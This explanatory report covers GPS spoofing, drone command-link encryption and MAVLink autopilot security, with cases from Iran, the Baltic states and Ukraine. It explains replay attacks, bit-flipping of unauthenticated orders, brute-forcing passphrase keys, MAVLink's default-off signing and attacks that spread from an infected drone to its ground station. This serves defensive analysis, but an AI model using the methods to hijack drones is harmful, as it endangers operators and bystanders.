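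A malfunction could still have left the aircraft intact. Stephen Trimble, an analyst at Flight Global, told Fox News that it might have run out of fuel. If its autopilot still worked, it could have glided down onto flat ground, which would also fit the damaged underside. Trimble also thought electronic interference was possible, since Iran had reportedly acquired a Russian system that he considered suitable for attacking the communications link.

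### Encrypted signals and replay

The strongest technical objection to Iran's story is that a CIA or Air Force drone should have been using military GPS. Predicting the military codes requires a secret key, so an outsider cannot generate signals that a properly secured receiver will accept. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports that Humphreys and others thought the claim was not credible for this reason.

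Some experts suggested that Iran got around the encryption of military GPS by jamming those signals, after which the drone fell back on civil GPS, which Iran could imitate. Shepard and colleagues mentioned this theory but called the Iranian claims highly questionable. The method would work only if the designers had programmed such a fallback, and no public document shows that they did.

An attacker can also use replay, or meaconing, which means recording genuine signals and retransmitting them without knowing the encryption key. Psiaki and Humphreys explain in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that this could in principle deceive even a military receiver, because the encrypted code is authentic. The attacker can delay the signals but cannot send them before they arrive. In the simplest form, the victim calculates the position of the antenna that made the recording, and its clock runs slightly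 late, which is not enough to lead an aircraft along a chosen path. A more elaborate system could produce other positions by delaying each satellite's signal separately, but the delay would still affect the clock, and a well-designed receiver could check for that.

A few years after the capture, Psiaki and Humphreys treated the RQ-170 as a rumoured case. They knew of no confirmed malicious attack that had used signals closely matched to the true ones, as the Texas tests had. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, the legal scholar Goldsmith (2011) doubted the engineer's story but thought it drew attention to a real weakness, since American drones had mostly flown against opponents with little ability to attack their electronics.

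A record of the drone's GPS and inertial readings could settle the question, but neither country has published one. The receiver model, the rules for choosing between sensors and the exact lost-link behaviour are also undisclosed. If the engineer was right, Iran steered the drone, but the public evidence establishes only that the United States lost contact with it and that Iran recovered it. That evidence is also consistent with jamming followed by a landing that Iran did not control, or with a fault and no attack.

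### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of using false GPS signals to send Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. It counted 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025, and said they had a range of 450 km. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, linked the alleged spoofing to several incidents that month. On 7 May a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert in Vilnius closed the airport and sent members of parliament to shelters.

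Ukraine's long-range drones are especially exposed because many fly north, close to the Baltic borders, towards Russian refineries and ports. An error of 20 km in the wrong direction is enough to push a drone across a border 20 km away, so no elaborate control is necessary.

The transmitters are evidence that Russia can mislead drones over a wide area, but they don't prove that it chose where these drones went. To hit a particular oil depot, an attacker would have to know each drone's true position and planned route and keep adjusting the error, as the Texas team had to do at 620 metres. Livingstone describes Russia as steering the drones, but the published facts fit equally well with a broad deception that made them stray. Some may not have received false positions at all, because a drone with a cheap inertial unit can drift across a border when jamming cuts off GPS.

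Russian drones can also stray into NATO airspace without either side intending it. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania. President Gitanas Nausėda said that Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026).

Attribution is harder still if an attacker deliberately uses a drone that looks like another country's. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) reported Lithuania's warning in August that Russia might attack Baltic infrastructure with drones made to look Ukrainian. Investigators can learn from wreckage who built a drone, but they may not be able to tell who launched it or why it left its route.

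### Defences and what they cost

One remedy is to authenticate civil signals, so a receiver can check that they came from a satellite. A system can sign the navigation data or hide short unpredictable sections in the ranging code. Signing the data is simpler but protects less, because position depends on when signals arrive, and an attacker may be able to relay signed data almost immediately while altering the timing. Unpredictable sections in the code make this much harder.

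Either method requires changes to satellites and receivers. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues complained that proposals for GPS had no dedicated funding and would leave five minutes between checks of each signal. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 15 km in that time. Europe's Galileo system has since introduced authentication for civil users, but a drone benefits only if its receiver performs the check. Military encryption is stronger, but every receiver needs a secret key, which is awkward for cheap drones that armies lose by the thousand. Neither approach keeps the signal available under jamming.

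Real satellite signals arrive from across the sky, whereas false ones often come from a single transmitter. A receiver with two or more antennas can compare directions and reject signals that all arrive from the same place. Some designs also reduce reception from the attacker's direction, which helps against jamming as well. These defences add hardware and weight, and Shepard and colleagues expected that even a single-antenna version then under development would make receivers several times more expensive. An antenna with *n* elements can generally suppress no more than *n* − 1 directions at once, so several well-separated transmitters can overwhelm an antenna with few elements.

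Drones already carry inertial units, so checking GPS against their readings requires little extra equipment. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested software that looks for a persistent disagreement between the GPS position and the drone's own prediction. In simulated flights, the software detected slow, covert spoofing in all 20 attack runs at each speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. With so few runs, the true detection rate at each speed could be as low as 84%. The detection threshold also allowed false alarms in 5% of flights without an attack, which would be a nuisance in regular service.

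Eldosouky and colleagues criticised earlier defences for detecting spoofing without telling the drone where it is. They proposed that a drone under attack work out its position from its distance to neighbouring drones. The method needs neighbours whose own positions are correct. If an attacker shifts the apparent positions of a whole group by the same amount, the distances between its members still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the attack. The swarm study describes this weakness, and fixing it requires some reference outside the group. Ground stations could provide one in friendly territory, but a drone deep in enemy territory cannot rely on them. One ground-station network that Eldosouky and colleagues cite detected spoofing in under two seconds and located the transmitter to within 150 metres after 15 minutes.

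A drone can also fly for a while without GPS on its inertial unit alone, though units that drift more slowly cost and weigh more. Cameras can correct the drift by matching the ground below to stored images, which gives a radio attacker no signal to forge. But this method needs computing power and up-to-date maps, and it works badly in cloud, in darkness without a suitable camera, and over water or snow with few landmarks. Humphreys told the House that GPS has a central role because it works in all weather and does not drift. Wartime firmware that lets drones fly without GPS, which a later section covers, must also deal with these limits.

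In 2012 the Texas team recommended that the United States require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kg). To pass, a drone would have to withstand or detect four standard attacks in a laboratory. The Hornet Mini, at about 10 pounds, would have been exempt.

Designers also have to decide what a drone does once it detects false signals. Several of the consumer models that Noh and colleagues tested stopped and hovered. This prevents an attacker from leading the drone away at that moment, but it still lets the attacker end the mission. An armed drone could be captured if it lands, or strike the wrong place if it flies on with an uncertain position.

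## Encrypting and authenticating the command link

False navigation signals mislead a drone without giving it an order. To give orders, an attacker has to get a message past the checks on the command link. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages on the link, and authentication lets the drone reject orders from anyone who lacks the right key.

### One order, protected step by step

Suppose a pilot orders a drone to fly east, on a heading of 90 degrees, which is 001011010 in nine binary digits. An unprotected ground control station transmits these digits as they are, so anyone in range can read them, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a different heading.

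To encrypt an order, the station and the drone use a shared secret key to generate the same random-looking string of bits, with a new string for each message. The station flips the bits of the order that line up with a 1 in the string, and the drone flips them back. An eavesdropper without the key cannot read the order.

The order is now secret, but an attacker can still tamper with it. If they guess that the order is 90, they can flip the digits in which 90 and 270 differ. The drone decrypts the result without error and turns west.

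| Stage | Digits |
|---|---|
| Order to fly heading 90 | 001011010 |
| Secret string made from the shared key | 110100111 |
| Message that the station transmits | 111111101 |
| Message after the attacker's changes | 010101001 |
| Order that the drone recovers | 100001110 (heading 270) |

Altering a radio message in transit is difficult, but an intruder who controls a relay or a network along the route could do it. With some other encryption methods, the altered message would decrypt to nonsense instead of 270, but the drone would still need a reliable way to recognise nonsense.

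An authentication code provides one. The station puts the encrypted order *c*, a message number *n* and a secret key *K* through a function that produces a short tag:

t = MAC(K, n, c)

The drone does the same calculation and discards the message if the result differs from the tag it received. Any change to the command makes the old tag wrong, and an attacker without the key can only guess the new one. A tag of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker who sent 100 forgeries a second would need about 250 days on average to guess correctly. Many systems use 128 digits, which makes guessing practically impossible.

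The channel from the drone to the ground also needs encryption and authentication. Otherwise, an attacker could send the crew a false altitude or speed and cause them to crash the aircraft.

### Old orders sent again

An attacker can also record a genuine order and transmit it again later, without reading or changing it. The authentication tag is still valid because someone with the key made it.

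The message number prevents this if the drone stores the highest number it has accepted and accepts only higher ones. After message 5,017, it rejects a recording of message 4,200. The attacker cannot relabel the recording as 5,018, because the tag covers the number. Lost messages leave harmless gaps in the sequence.

A drone must keep its message counter when it restarts. If the counter returns to zero under the same key, the drone will accept recordings of old commands. The station may also reuse a keystream, the secret string combined with each message to encrypt it. Anyone who combines two messages encrypted with the same keystream can cancel it out and see how the two commands differ. Designers therefore store the counter in memory that survives a restart or use a new key after every start.

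A counter alone does not stop an attacker from delaying an order. If the attacker jams the drone's receiver while recording the order, the drone has not received that order's number and will accept the recording until a later order arrives. A timestamp limits the delay by making each order expire after, say, two seconds. But the crew's clock and the drone's clock then have to agree, and many drones take their time from satellite navigation. An attacker who shifts that time with false signals could make a drone reject its own crew's orders as out of date.

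### Keys, and drones captured with them

These protections all depend on getting the same secret key into both machines and keeping it from everyone else. American forces commonly load keys with a handheld key loader, which technicians connect by cable to the radio or encryption unit. Keys expire on a schedule, and if both ends don't change together, the crew loses the link without any enemy action. When one crew launches a Reaper and another flies the mission, the aircraft needs keys that match at least two stations.

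Some equipment can also receive new keys by radio, which saves a visit by a technician. The sender encrypts each new key with another key reserved for that purpose. An enemy who has obtained the reserved key can read each new key as it arrives.

Public-key cryptography lets two machines agree on a secret without already sharing one. In the Diffie–Hellman method, both start from a public number *g*. The station picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, the drone picks *b* and sends gᵇ, and each can then calculate the shared secret, gᵃᵇ. Both machines use a kind of arithmetic in which working back from gᵃ to *a* is extremely slow. Elliptic-curve cryptography works the same way but uses points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers, which allows shorter keys.

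The machines also need digital signatures, because this key exchange does not establish who is at the other end. The holder of a private key makes a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Public-key calculations are slow, so most systems use them only at the start and then protect the traffic with the shared key.

A captured drone may still contain its keys. If 500 drones share one key, a single wreck can expose the other 499 until technicians change the key. If each drone has its own key, the enemy learns only the key to a drone they already hold, but the ground control stations have to manage 500 keys. Using a new key for each flight and erasing it afterwards also prevents the enemy from decrypting recordings of earlier flights.

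Erasing a drone's keys before an enemy can recover them is difficult. A crew can order the drone to erase them only while the link works, and a drone that erases them whenever it loses the link cannot reconnect after a few seconds of jamming. Designers can keep keys in memory that goes blank when the power fails, or in a tamper-resistant chip. The first method works well if the aircraft is wrecked, but less well if it comes down almost intact with its batteries charged, as the RQ-170 may have done.

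### What armed forces use

American forces protect classified information with encryption equipment that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified. The certification covers the whole device, including how it stores keys and what it does when a part fails. Many of the algorithms are public. The best known is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose 256-bit version the NSA approves for top-secret information if the equipment is also approved. AES-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for an attacker to try them all.

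Commercial drone manufacturers also often advertise AES-256. It is a strong algorithm, but the label doesn't show how the drone generates, stores and changes its keys, or whether its commands carry authentication codes. To encrypt sensitive but unclassified data, US federal agencies must use modules that have passed laboratory testing under the FIPS 140 standard. FIPS 140 validation is more informative than the AES-256 label, but it covers only the encryption module, not the whole drone.

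There is little public evidence about the command links of particular aircraft. After the loss of the RQ-170, Schneier (2011) wrote in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* that he had "assumed" strong encryption protected the command channel, and that it would be "a serious security design failure" if Iran had taken control. His earlier statement that the Predator's command link was encrypted deserves some caution for the same reason.

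Allied forces also need their links to work together. The American Common Data Link is a family of standards for carrying surveillance data and commands, and NATO's STANAG 7085 describes compatible links. Another NATO standard, STANAG 4586, covers the messages between ground control stations and drones. It distinguishes five levels of access:

1. receiving a drone's data through someone else
2. receiving it directly
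3. controlling the cameras or other payload
4. flying the aircraft
5. flying it, including launch and landing

These levels improve security only if the drone enforces them. An authentication code proves only that the sender has a key, not that the sender is entitled to fly the aircraft. If soldiers who only need the picture have the same key as the pilot, anyone who steals one of their terminals may be able to do much more than watch. Using separate keys for each level prevents this but means there are more keys to distribute.

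The US Defense Department keeps a list of approved small drones, known as Blue UAS, whose makers have passed a cybersecurity review and a check for prohibited foreign parts. Its buying policy now puts more weight on speed, and in July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. NSA-certified encryption equipment is poorly suited to that approach because units must account for each item and treat any loss as a security incident. Commercial AES-256 encryption is the usual compromise for drones their owners expect to lose.

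### Why cheap drones often fall short

Even cheap processors can run AES fast enough to encrypt short commands. Bandwidth is a bigger constraint. Long-range control links send small packets slowly, and a 16-byte authentication tag nearly doubles the length of a 20-byte message. Builders can shorten the tag, but many leave it out.

Much of the equipment also comes from hobby flying, where the main problem is two pilots accidentally interfering with each other. ExpressLRS, free software that many builders use for control links, pairs a transmitter and a receiver through a shared phrase. Its developers describe the phrase as a way to avoid such interference, not as a security measure. MAVLink, a common message format for free autopilots, can sign commands, but operators have to turn signing on.

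Key management may be the largest burden. A brigade that uses thousands of drones a month would have to load, match and change thousands of keys, often in a cellar near the front, and a drone with a mismatched key does not fly. An attack drone may be in the air for only 15 minutes, so an enemy has little time to analyse its link, and jamming it is usually easier than taking it over. Skipping authentication can be reasonable for a single flight, but it becomes dangerous when a whole series of drones accepts the same unprotected order, because an enemy who works out that order once can use it repeatedly.

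### Iran's claim to have taken over American drones

In February 2019, Iran's semi-official Fars News reported that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had penetrated an American command centre. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of its aerospace force, said that his forces had taken control of seven or eight drones that regularly flew over Iraq and Syria, and had monitored what they collected. If the claim is true, encrypting the radio link would not have helped, because inside the ground control station the video is already decrypted and the orders are not yet encrypted.

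Fars backed the claim with the footage that Bellingcat traced to the area around Haditha. It shows a surveillance flight, a forced landing and then an explosion, apparently filmed from another drone, that destroys an overturned aircraft. Someone had edited the footage heavily, speeding it up and hiding some of the data on the screen.

Bellingcat judged the pictures genuine but old. The crater first appears in satellite images taken between June 2016 and August 2017, and a reader later narrowed the date to one week in July 2016. The wreck's small fins and two weapon mounts under each wing match the Gray Eagle, a US Army drone. Army crews usually control it from within the region, not from the United States, so its network may have had a weakness that the Air Force's did not.

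A drone's camera footage doesn't show who was flying it, because someone who had only watched the feed would have the same file. Bellingcat argued that Iran, had it been in control, could have crashed the drone far more violently or tried to fly it to Iranian-controlled territory. The first point is weak, because anyone hoping to capture a drone would want a gentle landing. The second is stronger, because the drone came down where another aircraft was able to destroy it, almost certainly to keep it out of enemy hands. Iran plainly did not control the aircraft that filmed this strike, yet it had that footage too.

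The footage therefore supports, at most, the claim that Iran viewed video from the drones, and from far fewer than seven of them. It does not establish how Iran got the video. The date makes simple radio interception less likely than in 2008, since the Air Force had probably finished encrypting its Predators and Reapers by 2014, but the Army's Gray Eagles may have followed a different schedule. Bellingcat also suggested that Iran might have obtained the video from an ally with whom the United States shared it. To show that it controlled a drone, Iran would have needed to publish something like a record of its commands alongside the drone's response, and it has not done so.

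### What a secure link does not stop

A jammer can block a command link without knowing its encryption key, but a secret key can make jamming harder by determining how the signal hops between frequencies. If the link uses 100 channels and the jammer cannot predict the next one, it has to cover them all, with a hundredth of its power in each. A jammer with enough power can still block the link. Encryption also does not hide the transmission itself, so an enemy with direction-finding equipment may be able to locate the ground control station.

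Someone who steals a key can produce valid authentication tags, so the drone cannot distinguish the thief's commands from the crew's. Malware in the ground control station does not need to steal the key, because the encryption unit protects any command the computer sends it.

Satellite links depend on a company or agency that can switch the service off. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, carries much of Ukraine's military communications, including drone links. On 24 July 2025, a fault stopped it worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had gone down along the entire front.

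Russian forces had mounted Starlink terminals on attack drones, which let crews steer them far beyond the range of direct radio. Early in 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry imposed a speed limit intended to cut off terminals in flight. In February they restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals, so Ukrainian units had to register their own equipment to stay connected. These measures ended the Russian flights that relied on Starlink without anyone having to break encryption.

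This power ranks as "disrupting" on the five-step scale. The network operator cannot read or forge orders if the ground control station and the drone encrypt and authenticate them with their own keys before they enter the network. If the station and drone rely only on the network operator's encryption, an intruder in that operator's systems might be able to read and forge orders.

### The weaknesses AI found in 2026

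In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in several cryptographic methods. The findings the developers have described in detail mostly concern public-key methods, which a drone may use to agree on keys or check signatures. A link that uses AES with keys loaded by hand does not use those methods.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a flaw in HAWK, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the flaw cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the method, which had survived two years of expert review.

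RSA, an older method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a public key. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an early November result in which DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures that use 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Drones would be exposed mainly through old components that still accept the shorter keys.

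On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that form the basis of new standards meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM, one of these standards, sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes them efficient. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For a fixed number of components, its running time grows as

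n^(O(log n))

where *n* is the size of each component. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so making the components larger would add much less security than they had thought.

The standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the speed-up does not help against them in practice. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions. The group expects others to improve the attack but recommends that users continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine methods with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering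 your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned that hurriedly changing keys or algorithms could cause more harm than the attack.

A separate set of discoveries, still secret, is more pressing. On 2 December NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and told operators of military and classified systems to speed up their move to the new standards. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found the weaknesses. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a discovery that was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate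 threat and expected the ability to exploit the discovery to remain limited to states.

Officials have not named the algorithms. The NSA's list of methods for operators to look for includes all but two of the larger elliptic curves and leaves out RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used encryption software, concluded from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack works on ordinary computers. The best published attack on such a curve takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, and nobody outside the secret discussions knows how far the new attack lowers that figure.

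Some evidence supports this reading. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which does not necessarily mean that anyone can use the attack yet. Bellovin also thought that an AI system had found an algorithm nearly good enough to threaten some curves, as he wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). However, Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the guidance does not say the listed methods are weak, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway. The list could therefore be routine, although that would not explain the urgency.

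The NSA's examples are all methods for exchanging keys or making signatures. They don't include AES, but as long as the findings stay secret, that omission is only indirect evidence that shared-key encryption is unaffected.

If a drone and its ground control station agree on a key through a weakened elliptic curve, an enemy who records the exchange may be able to decrypt the whole flight's communications later. To send the drone orders, the enemy would have to recover the key before it lands, unless the drone and station reuse the key. That leaves minutes for a small attack drone, but can leave more than a day for a surveillance aircraft. The surveillance video may still be worth decrypting years later.

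Signatures give an attacker more time because a manufacturer may use one signing key for years. An attacker who took months to work out the key could still use it to make every device that trusts it accept false software. The NSA warned that the algorithms for checking firmware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, because designers often build them into the hardware. Some equipment already in service may need new chips.

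## MAVLink and open-source autopilots

Many small military drones exchange orders, positions and status reports with their ground control stations using MAVLink (Micro Air Vehicle Link), a public message protocol. The two leading open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, use it, and anyone may read, copy and change their code.

PX4 and ArduPilot both take an order such as "fly to this point", read the sensors and work out how fast each motor should turn. They also store missions, which are lists of points to visit and actions to carry out there. PX4 grew out of a student project at ETH Zurich. The Dronecode Foundation, a non-profit within the Linux Foundation, now hosts both PX4 and MAVLink. A separate community of volunteers and companies maintains ArduPilot.

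### Use in war

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases in an operation called Spider's Web. The drones ran ArduPilot, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, which quotes ArduPilot co-creator Chris Anderson: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago." Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says ArduPilot handled the navigation and let the drones continue along their paths autonomously. According to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025), President Zelensky reportedly suggested that up to 40 aircraft were destroyed, while American officials counted about 20 hit and 10 destroyed.

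PX4 is also in military use. Auterion, co-founded by PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, builds its flight software on PX4 and announced in 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian attack drones under a Pentagon contract. A conference abstract in UNLV's *Nefeli Georgilas*, on remotely exploitable flaws in PX4, also describes the autopilot as used in military environments.

The cheapest attack drones often don't run ArduPilot or PX4. Many use Betaflight, free software from drone racing, and receive commands through a hobby radio receiver. Even when a drone does run ArduPilot or PX4, that alone doesn't show how well its builders protected the communications link.

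### What a message contains

A message in the first version of MAVLink has eight fields, which ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics* lists in this order:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | A fixed value that shows where the message begins |
| Payload length | 1 | The number of bytes of data in the message |
| Sequence number | 1 | A count that rises with each message, so the receiver can notice losses |
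| System ID | 1 | The number of the drone or ground control station sending the message |
| Component ID | 1 | The part of that system that sent it, such as the autopilot or a camera |
| Message ID | 1 | The type of message, which determines how to read the data |
| Payload | 0–255 | The data, such as an order and its details |
| Checksum | 2 | A number calculated from the message, to catch transmission errors |

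None of these fields requires a secret. The sender fills in the system ID, so an outsider can enter the ID of the crew's station. The checksum detects errors caused by noise, but its formula is public, so an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a forged message. The sequence number returns to zero after 255 and only helps the receiver count lost messages, so it does not stop someone from resending an old message.

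*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) concludes that anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can insert commands. This is true only if the radio carrying the commands does not encrypt or authenticate them. In that case, forged messages amount to steering on the five-step scale. MAVLink also has commands that move servos, the small motors that builders of improvised bombers often use to open a bomb release, so a forged message might make such a drone drop its weapon.

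### How version 2 signs a message

The second version of MAVLink lets a sender add 13 bytes to prove that a message came from someone with the right key. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the official specification, assigns one byte to the link, six to the time and six to the signature:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(K, message, link, time)

K is a 32-byte secret key stored at both ends of the link. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any data into 256 random-looking bits. The drone checks this signature like any other authentication tag.

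The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. A drone rejects a signed message that is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. It tracks each link separately because a message sent over a slow radio may arrive after a newer one sent over Wi-Fi.

An attacker without the key could try to guess a signature. There are 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying them all would take

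2⁴⁸ ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 8,900 years

and the attacker would succeed after half that time on average. Common drone radios could barely carry so many guesses. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* puts their speed at 19.2 to 250 kilobits a second, and even the fastest has room for at most 1,250 of the shortest signed messages a second.

The practical weaknesses are disabled signing and exposed keys. Signing is optional, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that it is off by default. Even with signing turned on, the drone accepts every message until someone loads a key.

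PX4 stores the key on a removable memory card, so anyone who captures the drone can copy it. A poorly chosen key may be at risk even without a capture, because an eavesdropper can test guesses against a recorded message. No computer could find a random 32-byte key this way, but the specification also allows a key made from a phrase the user types. If the phrase is eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion a second would try them all in three and a half minutes.

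Protection against old recordings also has a gap. The specification recommends saving the time at least once a minute in case the drone restarts. PX4 saves it when someone loads a key and when the drone shuts down properly, but most operators switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. After a restart, the drone's clock may therefore be weeks behind, and the drone could accept a recording from an earlier flight until it gets the time from GPS or a genuine signed message.

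Programmers can also make mistakes in the code that handles keys. *Exploiting the Vulnerabilities in MAVLink Protocol for UAV Hijack* (2024) reported flaws in how Mission Planner, a popular ground control program, updated the secret key and in how ArduPilot checked for invalid timestamps.

On 31 March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about PX4 drones that do not use message signing. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an attacker who could reach such a drone's MAVLink interface could run commands in the autopilot's operating system without any cryptographic proof of identity. This gives an attacker more power than a forged flight order does, because it opens the software itself to interference. CISA listed the defence industry among the affected sectors. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the public record of the flaw, credits its discovery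 to Dolev Aviv of Cyviation, points users to message signing and lists no known exploitation at that date.

### Leaving encryption to the radio

Neither version of MAVLink encrypts messages. In *MAVLInk encryption*, a thread on PX4's forum, a maintainer said the team lacked the expertise to write encryption, check someone else's or respond to later security reports. He added that methods designed for the internet tend to fail over slow radio links, and doubted that MAVLink would ever have its own encryption.

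The maintainers leave encryption to the radio or the network. This is sensible, since badly designed encryption can give users false confidence, but protection then varies from one drone to the next. SiK, the firmware in many cheap drone radios, can encrypt with AES, but every radio in the network shares one fixed key.

Radio encryption also does not protect a message at points where equipment along the route decrypts it. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which a compromised 5G base station altered a command after removing the network's encryption. The connection stayed up and the ground control station showed a normal session, but the drone carried out the altered command. A MAVLink signature would have exposed the change.

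### What added protection costs

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) found that few operators use signing and cited limited hardware and performance as reasons. Recent measurements suggest that the radio is usually a tighter limit than the processor.

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, tested a system designed at the Portuguese Military Academy for commercial vehicles in army service. A small program at each end wraps every MAVLink message in a layer with a timestamp and a 16-byte authentication code, so neither ArduPilot nor the ground control software needs changing. A commander also issues each station a signed credential that specifies which vehicle the station may control, which commands it may send and when that permission ends. An enemy who captures a station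 can do only what its credential allows, until the credential expires or the commander revokes it.

Rebolo and colleagues ran a bench test with three rugged laptops and a tablet that stood in for the vehicle. Each message took 1 to 3 milliseconds to process. Over Wi-Fi, the commander's computer connected to a ground control station in 0.3 seconds. Over military tactical radios, which need almost a second to carry a message and its reply, the same connection took 16 seconds. The vehicle's reports also required about 32 kilobits a second, but the radios carried about 5. The researchers therefore kept the link to the vehicle on Wi-Fi and used the radios only between the commander and the stations.

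Unlike plain MAVLink signing, the credentials limit what a stolen key can do. But the test didn't include jamming, which could stop revocation notices from reaching the vehicle. The design also depends on 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, which may need replacing if the secret findings of December 2026 affect them.

Another safeguard checks whether messages follow the protocol's rules, such as the proper order for uploading a mission. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) tested such checks by uploading a 100-waypoint mission to simulated ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots. The added delay and memory use were small in absolute terms. The delay looked large in relative terms because both ends ran on one computer, where messages arrived in less than 30 microseconds, compared with a typical 2 to 5 milliseconds on a real link.

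Signatures meant to withstand quantum computers are much larger than conventional ones. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, a developer reported that the strongest version of ML-DSA took about half a millisecond to sign a command. However, the 4,627-byte signature would fill 19 MAVLink messages and take almost two seconds to send at 19.2 kilobits a second. Another participant objected that adding such a signature to every message would be unworkable. The developer's design uses these signatures only for critical commands, such as changes of flight mode. It protects routine data with a shared key, a process that takes about a microsecond per message.

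### From an infected drone to its fleet

In these designs the drone checks the orders it receives, but a ground control station also has to be careful with data from the drone. At a PX4 developers' conference in Prague in October 2026, the security researcher Nick Aleks (2026) presented attacks that start with an infected drone and spread to the station. He had audited six open-source projects for controlling drones or building control software, including Mission Planner and QGroundControl, and found that all six trusted data from the drone too much. He reported 14 findings, including two complete attacks that let an attacker run their own software on the operator's computer.

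An infected drone can attack ground control software in much the same way that a malicious e-mail attachment attacks a computer. The software constantly processes positions, status reports and other data from the drone. If its programmers assumed that this data would always be well formed, the drone can send a malformed message that the software mishandles. In the worst case, part of the message runs as a program.

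An attacker who uses an infected drone to get into the operator's computer could then reach every other drone that the station controls. Encryption and signing would not prevent this, because the infected drone is a legitimate member of the network and has the right key. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, notes that drones in a group already trust and communicate with each other, which also gives an attacker a route from one to the next.

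Sharing one signing key across a fleet makes this worse, because an infected drone can sign an order with the station's system ID and any other drone it can reach will accept the signature. With a separate key for each drone, an infected drone could impersonate the station only to itself. The station would still need to treat incoming data as potentially hostile, ideally by processing it in a program that cannot send orders.

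Aleks's attacks require the attacker to infect one drone first, for example by tampering with its software or handling it physically. He audited publicly available software, so his findings do not show that a Reaper's ground control station has the same flaws. They are more relevant to armies that fly many cheap drones from a few ordinary laptops, because one compromised station could let an attacker steer dozens of drones at once.

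### Searching open code with AI

Anyone can study the code of PX4 and ArduPilot and run it in a free simulator, so an attacker can practise without owning a drone. Defenders can do the same, and an army can check the software for hidden functions or repair it without waiting for a foreign supplier. Keeping code secret slows attackers but does not stop them, as the modified DJI firmware discussed later shows.

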